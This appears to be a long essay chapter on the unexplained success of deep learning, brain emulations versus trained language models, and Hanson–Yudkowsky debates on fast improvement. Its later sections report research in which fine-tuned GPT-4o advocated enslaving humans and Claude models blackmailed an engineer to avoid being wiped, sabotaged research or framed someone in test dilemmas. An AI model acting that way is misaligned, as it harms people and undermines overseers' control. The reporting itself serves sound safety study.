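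The main practical advice, to use about 20 tokens per weight, proved more reliable than the constants. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit supports it, although the original paper's constants implied about 70. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the number of weights in the original models was ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but the ratio stayed at about 20 whichever count they used. This ratio minimises the loss only for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now train small models on far more data than this because small models are cheaper to run.

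The formula is less accurate for models trained this way. It adds separate penalties for size and data, as if the two didn't interact. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found errors of several percent when size and data were badly out of balance. They raised the sum of the two penalties to a power k, which they also fitted to data. Setting k = 1 gives the original formula. In a test on three runs larger than any used for fitting, the change cut the average error from 5.17% to 0.70%. In the same kind of test on another team's runs, the error fell only slightly, from 2.46% to 2.31%.

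Extrapolation is also harder than a good fit would suggest. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the formula to only the runs in Hoffmann's data that used less computation, then used it to predict runs that used up to fifty times as much as the largest run in the fit. The predictions were noticeably worse than the formula's fit to the full data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied four published sets of training runs and found that very different constants could fit each set equally well. When these fits were extended to much larger models, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

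Engineers can therefore forecast the loss without understanding the network, but only within limits that they are still discovering. The loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so no one can tell from a forecast of 1.94 whether the model will be able to add, or how it would do so. Hoffmann and colleagues learned how well Chinchilla did on MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects, by testing the finished model. It scored 67.5%, more than 7 points better than Gopher. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that it is practically impossible to predict which abilities will appear as networks grow, even though people understand the basic units and how small networks work. The essay calls this "creation without understanding", but concedes that the phrase exaggerates somewhat.

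### Networks that memorised nonsense

Modern neural networks often have far more weights than training examples, yet they often do well on examples they have not seen. Engineers would understand training better if they could explain why. In classical learning theory, how well a system does on new examples depends on how many different patterns it is able to fit. If someone can draw only straight lines, and one of them passes close to a hundred data points, the line probably reflects something real, whereas a perfect fit means very little if they can draw any squiggle they like. By this reasoning, networks with far more weights than training examples should memorise their examples and do badly on anything new.

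A defender of the classical account could reply that training can only reach fairly simple patterns, however many weights a network has. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained ordinary networks on standard image-recognition data after replacing the correct labels with random ones, so that no pattern connected the images to their labels.

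The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but inevitably did no better than chance on new images. When trained on the correct labels, the same networks had low error on new images too. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that networks able to fit only simple patterns would have failed on the random labels during training.

Limited flexibility therefore can't explain why these networks generalise. Zhang and colleagues also looked at regularisation, which refers to techniques that discourage overcomplicated solutions. It sometimes helped, but networks could generalise without it, and it was not enough by itself to make them generalise.

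The experiment showed that the standard explanation of generalisation at the time didn't work for the most successful systems. It didn't show that nobody can explain generalisation, and many researchers later looked for a better explanation. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) reported that nobody had yet found a satisfactory one. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) still describes the experiment's result as a breakdown of traditional theory for networks with more weights than examples.

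### Theory and alchemy

Accepting an award for a ten-year-old paper at a large machine learning conference in December 2017, the researcher Ali Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. He accepted that it worked. Alchemists had also made real progress in metallurgy, glass and dyes, but they believed they could turn lead into gold. Rahimi thought alchemy was acceptable for sharing photos, but not for systems that affected healthcare or public debate. He wanted researchers to do simple experiments and prove simple theorems more often, so that they would know why their methods worked and when those methods would fail.

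Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, replied publicly that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought the demand for theory had already done harm. In his view, researchers had neglected neural networks for years, despite evidence that they worked, partly because nobody could prove much about them.

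LeCun was right about the order in which things happened, and the progress of neural networks since 2017 supports him. But Rahimi mainly worried about relying on a method that nobody can explain. A long run of successes only partly answers that worry, because an engineer who doesn't know why a technique works will find it hard to predict when it will stop working.

Simon and colleagues agree with parts of both positions. They also cite the steam engine as a case of technology coming first, but they call current understanding of deep learning primitive. They say engineers found their training methods largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in everyday work. They still expect a theory to emerge, which they call "learning mechanics", and point to some early pieces of it. Theorists can fully solve the training of certain simplified networks (the doubling network is a very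 small example). They can also analyse what happens as networks become infinitely wide, and can choose settings such as the learning rate on a small network and transfer them to a large one.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes deep learning theory as a less unified field, made up of partly overlapping research programmes. These cover separate questions: what networks can represent, why training reaches useful solutions and why those solutions work on new data. The answers in each programme depend on its own assumptions.

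Even if Simon and colleagues are right, their theory would leave a lot unexplained. They want it to predict broad statistics of training and performance, as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They don't expect it to describe everything inside a network. Engineers could use it to understand why training works and what loss to expect, but they might still not know how a particular network adds numbers.

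### "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence"

Yudkowsky compared AI researchers to alchemists nine years before Rahimi did. His essay *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* appeared in December 2008, during his debate with Hanson, and begins with a conversation with a non-technical man who admires neural networks because "they solve problems and we don't have any idea how they do it". Yudkowsky replies that ignorance is a fact about the ignorant person, so it can't be what makes the networks work, and that not knowing how one's AI works is bad. The man says that intelligence is too hard to understand, so people need to build AI without understanding it. Yudkowsky answers that even if they could, they couldn't predict that the outcome would be good.

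The essay then describes five proposals for building AI this way:

1. Buy a supercomputer that can perform as many operations per second as a human brain, and run the most advanced available neural network algorithms on it.
2. Wait for the internet to become so large and complex that intelligence emerges from it.
3. Program a huge number of common-sense facts into a computer.
4. Scan the brain in enough detail to duplicate it part by part.
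5. Use an enormous amount of computing power to evolve AI, since natural selection produced the human brain.

Yudkowsky described all five as ways to make yourself believe that you can build AI without understanding intelligence. He added that this belief isn't necessarily false. He thought duplicating the brain or evolving an AI would eventually work, although evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He didn't say the same about the other three.

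He was mainly criticising people who treat the mystery of intelligence as a property of intelligence and not as a gap in their own knowledge. He argued that they tend to look for something big to apply to the problem. Alchemists, for example, memorised what various acids did without knowing that they lacked chemistry. Such subjects became much easier once scientists gained insight into them. He complained that neural network enthusiasts had accused the older, logic-based school of AI of many faults, but never of failing to understand intelligence, because the same charge applied to them.

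In the comments, Hanson warned against overrating insight. Some systems "can just be a mass of details", he wrote, and to master them you have to master the details. He said anyone counting on powerful insights should ask how often they occur and how many would be needed, and he didn't find the track record encouraging. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone is likely to find them in a reasonable time. Another commenter expected insight to play a small part in AI, alongside a great deal of "parameter tweaking that we don't understand".

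The commenter's guess looks very good today. The first proposal also looks much better than it did in 2008, although it left out the huge quantities of data that training requires. Even the third loosely resembles what happened, because a language model absorbs an enormous number of facts, though it learns them from ordinary text without anyone having to program them in.

Yudkowsky's defenders can point out that he never said neural networks would fail. When the man in the dialogue says that networks solve problems mysteriously, Yudkowsky doesn't deny that they solve them. His most direct objections are about knowing what an AI will do. They are part of the case for building AI from a design we understand, and the success of deep learning doesn't refute them.

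This defence is too generous to the essay as a whole. Yudkowsky also used his comparison with flight there, and he warned of the "interminable hell" of not solving the problem of intelligence. Both concern how hard it is to get a machine to work, and a reader who took them seriously in 2008 would have expected little from large neural networks. Deep learning has refuted the claim that a lack of insight into intelligence is a serious obstacle to building capable AI.

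The flying-machine comparison leaves out a middle position between ignorance and theory. The Wright brothers didn't have a full theory of aerodynamics, but they tested small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel and measured the lift. Scaling formulas are also based on measurements rather than a full theory. Yudkowsky wrote that hopes without insight tend to be unjustified because people lack the knowledge that would justify them. This was a fair criticism of anyone in 2008 whose only argument was that brains are big. By 2022 developers had measurements from hundreds of training runs, which gave them good reason to expect a lower loss from a larger run, although they still had no theory of intelligence.

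Hanson's comment was more accurate, but it doesn't describe deep learning exactly either. A trained network does look like a mass of details, but he wrote as if people would have to master these details themselves. Gradient descent let engineers put billions of them into a network without knowing what they were. If mastering a system includes being able to explain it, nobody has mastered these networks yet.

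### The objection that networks are already understood

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) reject the claim that nobody understands neural networks. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, they argue that people know the mechanism of these networks because people designed and built them, and that people also know what the networks are for and what mathematical function they are trained to approximate. They say calling such systems black boxes is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst", because it uses the mystery of the human mind to help sell AI. They accept that people can't always predict or control what a network will do, but say that the same is true of every computational system, from pendulums to databases.

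A network's opacity is no reason to think that it is conscious or beyond explanation. Yudkowsky similarly insisted that ignorance is not a property of the thing one is ignorant about. Simon and colleagues also stress that nothing about the learning process is hidden. In their view, it is hard to understand because it is so complex.

Guest and colleagues are plainly right about two of the four things a builder might understand. Engineers know exactly what each artificial neuron computes, and they know the training procedure.

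Their argument is weaker on internal organisation. Someone could know that the doubling network's weights are 1.29 and 1.55, and how each was obtained, without noticing that the network doubles its input. Here, multiplying the two weights is enough to see it. In a large network, working out how the weights combine to produce an ability takes a research project, and most of that research has not been done. Gyges accepts that a language model is literally a bundle of statistics about words, but finds this about as informative as knowing that a river is water.

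Engineers also can't tell what a network has learned just from knowing which function they asked it to approximate. In Zhang's experiment, memorising the training examples was enough to get a very low training error. An engineer who sees a low training error therefore knows that the network answers those examples correctly, but not whether it has memorised them or found a pattern that will also hold for new ones. To find out, the engineer has to test the network or examine its internals.

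Guest and colleagues are right that people can understand many systems without being able to predict how they will behave in new situations. A physicist can't say where a chaotic double pendulum will be in ten minutes, but she can prove from its structure that, unless something pushes it, it will never swing higher than its energy allows. Engineers can seldom use a large network's weights to rule out behaviour in this way.

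## What a copied mind inherits and what an imitating model may lack

A brain scan would be no better than a network's weights for ruling out bad behaviour, but that doesn't make ems and networks equally dangerous. Although airline passengers can't read the pilot's brain, they have good reason to think the pilot wants to land safely. The risk from an opaque mind depends on its motives, and on how much people can find out about them without looking inside.

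### What a diary leaves out

Zanichelli and colleagues explain the difference between an emulation and a simulation by imagining a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could pick up the writer's style and opinions well enough to be convincing. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent a plausible one. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory the way the writer does, or report that it had none.

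Zanichelli and colleagues attribute this to an information bottleneck, since a diary contains far less information than it would take to specify the writer's brain. A million-word diary takes up about 6 megabytes. A human brain has more than a hundred trillion synapses, so even at one byte each, a record of their strengths would take up over 100 million megabytes, or about 17 million times as much. Most of this detail may have little to do with the writer's character, but a great many different minds could still have written the same diary.

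Suppose the diarist mentions ten occasions when a shop assistant gave her too much change and she handed it back. She may be honest, or she may be afraid of being caught. Both motives fit all ten entries, and either would lead her to hand the money back next time, but they would lead her to act differently if she found a wallet in an empty street. An accurate emulation would have whichever motive she has, even if its makers had no idea which it was. A model trained on the entries might learn either motive, or some third rule that fits the entries but isn't a human motive.

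### Motives that nobody has to find

The safety argument for ems is that copying avoids this problem. A person's motives depend on how her brain is organised, just as her memories do. If an emulation reproduces that organisation accurately enough, it will have her motives, without anyone having to locate them in the scan. An emulation of an honest and kind person should therefore be honest and kind.

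In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon called emulations a known quantity compared with AIs. "They have our values", she said, and she thought they would care whether her listeners stayed alive, though she added "maybe". She compared designing a powerful AI with acceptable values to threading a needle, because values vary starkly even among animals, and the range of possible values seems much larger. The makers of an emulation wouldn't have to design its values. They could choose whom to scan, and they could ask people who had known the candidate for decades.

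A lot depends on how accurate "accurately enough" has to be. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, asks what it would take for a simulated person not to be crazy or psychotic. He considers a physical process D that would produce valuable and trustworthy information if it ran for long enough, such as a person thinking about a hard problem, and a faster simulation of it, S_D. The simulation is adequate if people who use it in place of D can expect results of nearly the same value. If V is the expected value, the condition is roughly:

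|V(S_D) − V(D)| < ε

Yudkowsky points out that "adequate" is a value-laden word when applied to a brain emulation. An engineer can't test for it just by adding up errors in voltages or firing times. A tiny delay in every nerve pulse might be harmless, while a slightly weaker response to one chemical might change what the person is willing to do. The main attraction of copying was that the makers wouldn't need to know how brains produce character, but they would need some of that knowledge to tell which errors matter.

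Hanson expected early emulations to fail by going mad, which would be easy to notice. It would be harder to notice that an emulation cared slightly less about other people than the original did if it still talked sensibly and remembered its childhood. Slightly wrong rules for changing synapses might cause this change, and the emulation might not notice anything wrong with itself.

Even a perfect copy would live in conditions that no human has experienced. Salamon imagined a project with a four-year lead over its rivals running its ems a thousand times faster than life, which would give them four thousand years to design safety measures for AI. A person's past behavior covers only a few decades of ordinary life, so it can't show how she will behave after centuries among copies of herself, knowing that somebody can delete her. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, Yudkowsky classed ems as modified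 humans, with the usual advantages and disadvantages. He worried that clever people who "seemed nice at first" would slowly go insane, all in the same way, and that they would resent being exploited. A hundred copies of one person are more likely to break down together than a hundred different people.

Ems might also not stay human for long. Salamon warned that brains can "become inhuman fast" once people start editing them to improve them. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that fierce competition could force everyone to adopt software changes that made ems more productive, even if those changes risked insanity or altered values. He thought this could eventually produce a population that earlier humans and ems would consider worthless.

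The argument also depends on human motives being good enough. When Salamon said that ems have our values, her slide showed soldiers marching. Human motives include ambition, revenge and loyalty to one's own side. Laws and other people of similar power restrain us, but a brain scan copies neither, so someone who has always been a decent colleague may not be a decent ruler of a million copies of herself.

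Despite these objections, a faithful copy of a carefully chosen person would probably have better motives than a mind picked at random from all the minds people might build. But it is hard to verify that a copy is faithful, and the original person's life provides the least evidence about the situations where the copy would have the most power.

### Testing people and restoring them

In comments during the 2008 debate, Shulman described how a country might control ems without understanding them. It would scan only people selected for intelligence, expertise and loyalty, then test the loyalty of the resulting ems exhaustively, sometimes testing copies to destruction. It would regularly return the ems to saved states and have earlier versions check whether learning or modification had changed the values of later ones. A tester could do nearly all this without knowing how a brain produces loyalty,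 because the original person's saved state serves as the standard.

Shulman offered this as a way one country might come to dominate the world, and said he would prefer treaties with inspections. His 2010 paper developed the idea into what he called a superorganism, a group of related ems willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Each copy would work briefly, then consent to be deleted and replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state, so its values would have no time to drift. He noted that a government could use such copies to enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Rival countries could also form joint inspection teams and regularly restore their members to an earlier state, so that nobody would have to fear what the inspectors had learned.

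Hanson doubted that copies would stay united. He replied in 2008 that profit-seeking firms would mostly scan people for their sanity and earning power, and that such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight or ideologues split into factions. In a later post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he suggested that Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file that is cheap to store and copy. Hanson thought it far from obvious that values can easily be separated from the rest of a large mind. Copies that do different jobs will adapt to them, which may change their values, and it might be expensive to detect and correct the changes.

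Constantly restoring the copies would avoid this, but Hanson thought it would greatly reduce innovation. If one copy becomes a good surgeon and another a good lawyer, there may be no easy way to merge their skills into one mind. He also argued that evolution and culture have already made people quite good at being loyal to a team, so increasing that loyalty might weaken something else, such as mental agility. In his view, ems could get most of the benefits of coordination with fewer drawbacks through contracts and property rights.

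Whether a group of copies could get far ahead of everyone else is a separate question from whether its values would stay the same. On values, both men have a point. Restoring a copy prevents drift, but only by erasing what the copy has learned. That loss is small after an hour of paperwork but serious after two years of research.

Testing would be much more powerful with emulations than with ordinary people. A psychologist can't put the same person through a thousand staged temptations without her noticing, but copies started from one saved state would remember none of the earlier tests. The psychologist could also change one detail at a time to see whether a copy returns lost money because she is honest or because someone is watching. But the tests can only include temptations that somebody thought of, and every copy would share any flaw they miss. Shulman also mentioned observing an emulation's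 software directly, which would help only if somebody could interpret it.

### Research that stops halfway

Partial understanding of the brain could be more dangerous than very little. Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, expected crude emulations with distorted, only roughly human minds to become possible before emulations that preserve a person's beliefs and desires. Even before the crude emulations, he thought, the research would probably produce AI that borrows from the brain without copying anyone. A team that worked out how the cortex learns could build a machine that learns the same way, without reproducing the parts of the brain involved in sympathy or shame. The machine would be capable in a recognisably human way, but the safety argument for ems wouldn't apply to it.

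Salamon pointed out in her talk that emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and that progress in any of them would also speed up brain-like AI. She was least certain about whether anyone could make emulation come first. According to Shulman, Yudkowsky thought that accurate emulations of particular people would be safer than AIs in general, but that pushing the research forward would probably produce brain-inspired AI or poor emulations first. These views are consistent, because someone can want accurate emulations and still oppose the research if it is likely to produce something worse first.

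Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also concluded that the risk probably depends on the order in which the research happens. They suggested that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more ems would then exist at the start. Scans of many different people could be stored until the remaining biology was understood and then run at the same time, so the first ems would not all be copies of one person. Eckersley and Sandberg called this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario than their main one, that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, while slower computers made its effects more gradual.

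All of them worried about a machine that had human abilities but lacked the mechanisms behind human motivation. Such machines now exist, but engineers built them by training them on text, with hardly any new brain research.

### Everybody's diary

Developers train language models on writing by a vast number of people. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about a million times as much text as the million-word diary. All this text helps a model learn what writers have in common, though it doesn't help the model reproduce any one of them. People with very different lives all write about promises, grief and fairness. A model that predicts how a character will react to a betrayal, or how strangers will respond to a cruel joke, needs some grasp of what people want and disapprove of.

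The strongest argument that text passes on human values is that a language model already has a workable concept of kindness. Designers used to worry that they would have to define kindness in code, but developers can now refer to it in plain English. This makes the delicate task Salamon described a good deal easier.

A mind can understand kindness without being kind. Con artists, for example, are often excellent judges of what other people feel. A language model's training text also includes the words of con artists, tyrants and fictional robots that turn on their makers, and the model reduces its error by continuing all of them convincingly. In this respect, a model at the end of its first round of training is more like a large cast of characters than a person. Because it isn't a copy of anyone's brain, it may learn to produce kind words without acquiring whatever causes a person to say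 them.

Researchers call these characters personas. To make the trained network a useful product, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Much of this fine-tuning brings out a single persona, a helpful and honest assistant. If the assistant's good motives were as stable as a person's, a little unrelated training shouldn't undo them.

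### When training on code changed a model's character

Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. When they asked the model a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they went against what its developers and users would want. Some said that AIs should enslave humans, and others gave malicious advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

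In one comparison, the users explained that they needed insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was as insecure as before, but the model trained on it did not become broadly misaligned. This suggests that the misalignment came from what the code implied about the assistant. A malicious character would secretly give someone dangerous code, and the training seems to have brought out other traits of that character.

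This would be an odd change in a person. A programmer whose boss makes her write sloppy code for a month may become cynical about her job, but she is unlikely to start recommending the enslavement of humanity. Her body, her childhood and the people she loves also help keep her character stable. A faithful em would keep the psychological effects of these, whereas the assistant persona evidently had less to keep it stable.

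Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but uneven, with much worse answers to some questions than to others. Using recordings of a model's internal activity as it read each test question before any narrow training, they could partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but found none that convincingly kept the model better aligned while teaching it the narrow task equally well.

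### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied an unintended failure. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that models from several companies sometimes did seriously unethical things in fictional dilemmas. In one, Claude has access to an organisation's email and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe Claude and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes tried to blackmail him.

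Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour and concluded that it mostly hadn't. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct was ordinary chat, so it didn't cover situations where the model acts on its own with tools. They think Claude took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from its initial training text about how AIs behave in such stories.

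Two results support this explanation. In a dilemma about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, although it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. Training a model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that behave well made it misbehave significantly less, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or the other test dilemmas.

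The team then compared several kinds of fine-tuning. The rates below are averages over three dilemmas, in which Claude can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
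| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Thousands of examples of correct behaviour had surprisingly little effect when they didn't include good reasons. The diarist's ten entries suggest why. An assistant that declines to blackmail someone may care about him or may just not have considered blackmail, and training on the refusal alone doesn't settle which the model learns. Examples with reasons rule out more of the alternatives. The advice worked well although the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's values, the rate went back up to 19%.

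A low score on the dilemmas could also be misleading. Training directly on similar dilemmas lowered the score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that had the broader kind of training.

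*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives an even clearer example of behaviour failing to determine values. Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained models on documents discussing a model spec, which is a statement of how a model should behave. Two models with different specs then went through identical fine-tuning and came out with different values, so nobody could have predicted each model's values from the fine-tuning examples alone.

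Developers can influence the values a model draws from its examples. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's values, along with stories, to reduce the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Some stories showed characters with good mental health, who set boundaries and handled criticism calmly. The team reasoned that much of what a model learns about personas comes from human psychology, so a character with these habits might be stable in other ways too. Adding such stories reduced misbehaviour further, by a factor of 1.3 to 3, though the team doesn't know whether the mental health or just the kindness made the difference.

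The team found that a model gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself. They took this as a sign that the model had not fully adopted the persona. The gap appeared even in Claude Opus 4.5. An actor's views also differ from her character's, but the audience can learn about her outside the role.

### What carries over from ems to trained models

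The argument from inherited motives applies only partly to a model trained on human text. The text gives the model human concepts and makes decent, human-like characters available to it. An accurate brain scan would also preserve the causes that keep one character in control, but training on text doesn't guarantee this. Developers have to establish the character themselves, and training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad code was enough to disrupt it. Later models may well be more stable, but that stability would come from how developers trained them rather than from inheritance.

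The character reference doesn't carry over to a trained model, because the model has no original. This also makes Yudkowsky's standard of adequacy hard to apply. The makers of an em could at least compare it with recordings and memories of the person it was copied from, and ask whether she would have done the same. A language model's developers can compare it with a written description of the character they want, but a description, like a diary, fits many possible minds.

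Shulman's methods of control apply almost completely to trained models. A trained model is a file, so developers can save, copy and restore it, and run thousands of copies through staged temptations. Most chatbots start each conversation from the same fixed weights, which is close to his plan of replacing each worker with a fresh copy after a short shift. Hanson's objection also applies, because a model restored to its saved state loses whatever it learned on the job unless someone keeps a record.

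Testing a trained model is further complicated because its training data may describe the test. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose original training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models couldn't recognise it. They also say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other scenarios, and that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

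Trained models are easier to study than ems would be in one way, because developers can change the stories in a model's training data or remove a training step and then measure what happens. Nobody can run a comparable experiment on a person by raising her twice, once with a cruel teacher and once without, to see how her character differs. Developers can learn a good deal from such experiments about where a model's motives come from, even if they can't find those motives in its weights.

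## Whether systems that nobody understands can improve quickly

People can try to improve a mind that they can copy, test and restore. They might make it cleverer, or make it need less computing power so that the same computers can run more copies. Hanson expected builders of brain emulations to find some big efficiency gains easily and then slow down, partly because they wouldn't understand the minds they were trying to improve. Fast improvement wouldn't necessarily put one project far ahead of its rivals, since ten rivals could all be improving very fast at once.

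### Thousands of small insights

On Hanson's small-innovations view, deep insights are rare and most progress comes from a very large number of minor improvements. People find the easy ones first, so later gains take more work. He told Gizmodo that humans have inherited "a vast storehouse of tricks", and that there aren't five magic equations that would make machines smart at everything. A mind made of many such tricks would be hard to redesign even if people could read it. If they can't, they can only change small parts and see what happens.

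When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject in 2008, Hanson's main historical example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team developed a working hypertext system and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and email. If a few key insights were enough to start runaway improvement, this team should have had a good chance. But its tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that the team would have done much better even if it had seen modern software. He thought good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

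Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's project lacked a strong enough feedback loop. He thought the most important factor was how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities. A mouse may save an engineer time, but it doesn't make her better at inventing. An AI that improves its own design would be a better designer the next day. This is a fair reason not to treat Engelbart as a precedent for AI, though his story shows that someone can have the right ideas decades early and still be unable to exploit them alone.

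Hanson's expectations about editing ems follow from his general view. In 1994 he argued that if people understood the brain poorly, they wouldn't be able to modify it much. He noted that even evolution has mostly left the brain's old, complex systems alone and wrapped new modules around them. In *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) similarly assumes that nobody can usefully reorganise an em's mind beyond a limited set of tweaks. The tweaks would still matter, since one of the book's milestones for a competitive em economy is the availability of a thousand useful ones. But Hanson assumes this limit for the scenario and doesn't derive it from anything known about how brains respond to editing.

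### How "gradual" can still be fast

Hanson expects rapid change as well as gradual change. In his 1994 essay, he predicts a "sharp transition" to a world dominated by uploads, beginning when investors find they can profit from creating them. In *The Age of Em*, the world economy doubles every few weeks. At one doubling every three weeks, it would grow more than 100,000-fold in a year.

Very little of this growth comes from better minds. Raising and educating a worker takes about twenty years today, but a factory could make an em's hardware as quickly as any other machine, and copying a trained em onto it would be easy. Hanson bases his estimate partly on how long factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and partly on how much growth sped up after earlier transitions, such as the one from farming to industry. He thinks innovation would matter less to an em economy than to ours,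 because more of its growth would come from adding workers and machines. The economy could therefore grow enormously while each em remained about as clever as the person it came from.

Ems could also do a lot of slow work in a short time. A typical em in the book runs about a thousand times faster than a human. At that speed, a century of trial and error would take a little over five weeks, so progress that seemed slow to em researchers could seem fast to humans.

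Opacity may affect how quickly the minds become more capable or cheaper to run, and whether that improvement speeds up or slows down. It has little effect on how fast a factory can make computers.

### Making ems a thousand times cheaper

In *Emulations Go Foom*, his main post on ems in the 2008 debate, Hanson imagined a project that had just produced its first sane and cooperative em. The engineers would next try to make the em cheaper by testing many shortcuts, checking each time that it stayed sane. He expected them to improve efficiency by several orders of magnitude quite easily, but thought further gains would soon become hard to find.

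Yudkowsky could accept that someone might emulate a whole bird without understanding flight, but he found it much less plausible that they could make the emulated bird a thousand times more efficient without understanding how it worked. He argued that anyone who could make an em that much more efficient without driving it insane would also be able to upgrade it. By this reasoning, Hanson's scenario couldn't include both enormous efficiency gains and minds that stayed roughly human.

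Hanson answered that he was measuring the savings relative to a wasteful starting point. The first team to succeed would probably include far more detail than necessary because it wouldn't know which details mattered, and he thought the 2008 roadmap supported this view.

His answer works for one way of reducing the computation an em needs. Suppose the first em tracks the voltage at hundreds of points along every neuron. An engineer could try a simpler neuron model that tracks ten, compare it with the old version, and keep it if the em behaves the same way. Three changes that each cut the computation tenfold would together cut it a thousandfold. The engineer would have learned something about neurons but very little about thinking. This method wouldn't work for upgrading the em, because she would want the new version to behave differently from the old one and would have no original to compare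 it with.

Yudkowsky's objection is stronger once the engineers have removed the waste. As the roadmap noted, someone who replaces a whole brain region with a short program must know what the region computes, and a team with that knowledge could probably improve on the original. The side-by-side test would also be slower than it sounds, because errors in the rules for changing synapses might take months to show.

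So Hanson's view that big early savings would be followed by slower progress is reasonable, at least while the engineers don't know how the brain is organised. But they might learn this fairly quickly. Shulman, who wrote two guest posts for the debate, pointed out that researchers could experiment on working ems to find out exactly how human minds work. He also doubted that Hanson's experience of how difficult AI research was could tell us much about what a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann could do at a thousand times human speed.

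Ems that need little computing power might speed up research even if nobody ever upgraded one. If a project has enough hardware to run 10,000 em researchers and then cuts the computing power each one needs by a factor of a thousand, it can run ten million on the same hardware. Some of them can work on making ems more efficient still.

### Shulman's growth model

Shulman described this feedback with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the design of ems. The hardware, *h*, is the amount of computing equipment the project has. The efficiency, *e*, is the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on *s*, because past research made the ems cheaper. The stock of knowledge then grows at the rate

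ds/dt = h · e(s)

which just says that the project adds one researcher-year for every researcher it runs for a year. Shulman didn't specify how efficiency depends on research. A simple choice is to make *e* proportional to s^λ, where λ (lambda) measures how well research pays off. Each time the stock of research doubles, efficiency increases by a factor of 2^λ. If λ is 0.5, that factor is about 1.4. If λ is 1, it is 2, and if λ is 1.5, it is about 2.8.

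Suppose a project has accumulated 10,000 researcher-years and has enough hardware to run 10,000 em researchers. If x is the stock of research divided by 10,000, the equation becomes dx/dt = x^λ, with time in years. The time needed to go from x = a to x = b is the integral of x^(−λ) from a to b. For λ = 0.5, the first doubling takes 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83 years.

| λ | First doubling of research | Second doubling | Each later doubling |
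|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 years | 1.17 years | Takes 1.41 times as long as the one before |
| 1 | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | Takes the same time |
| 1.5 | 0.59 years | 0.41 years | Takes 0.71 times as long as the one before |

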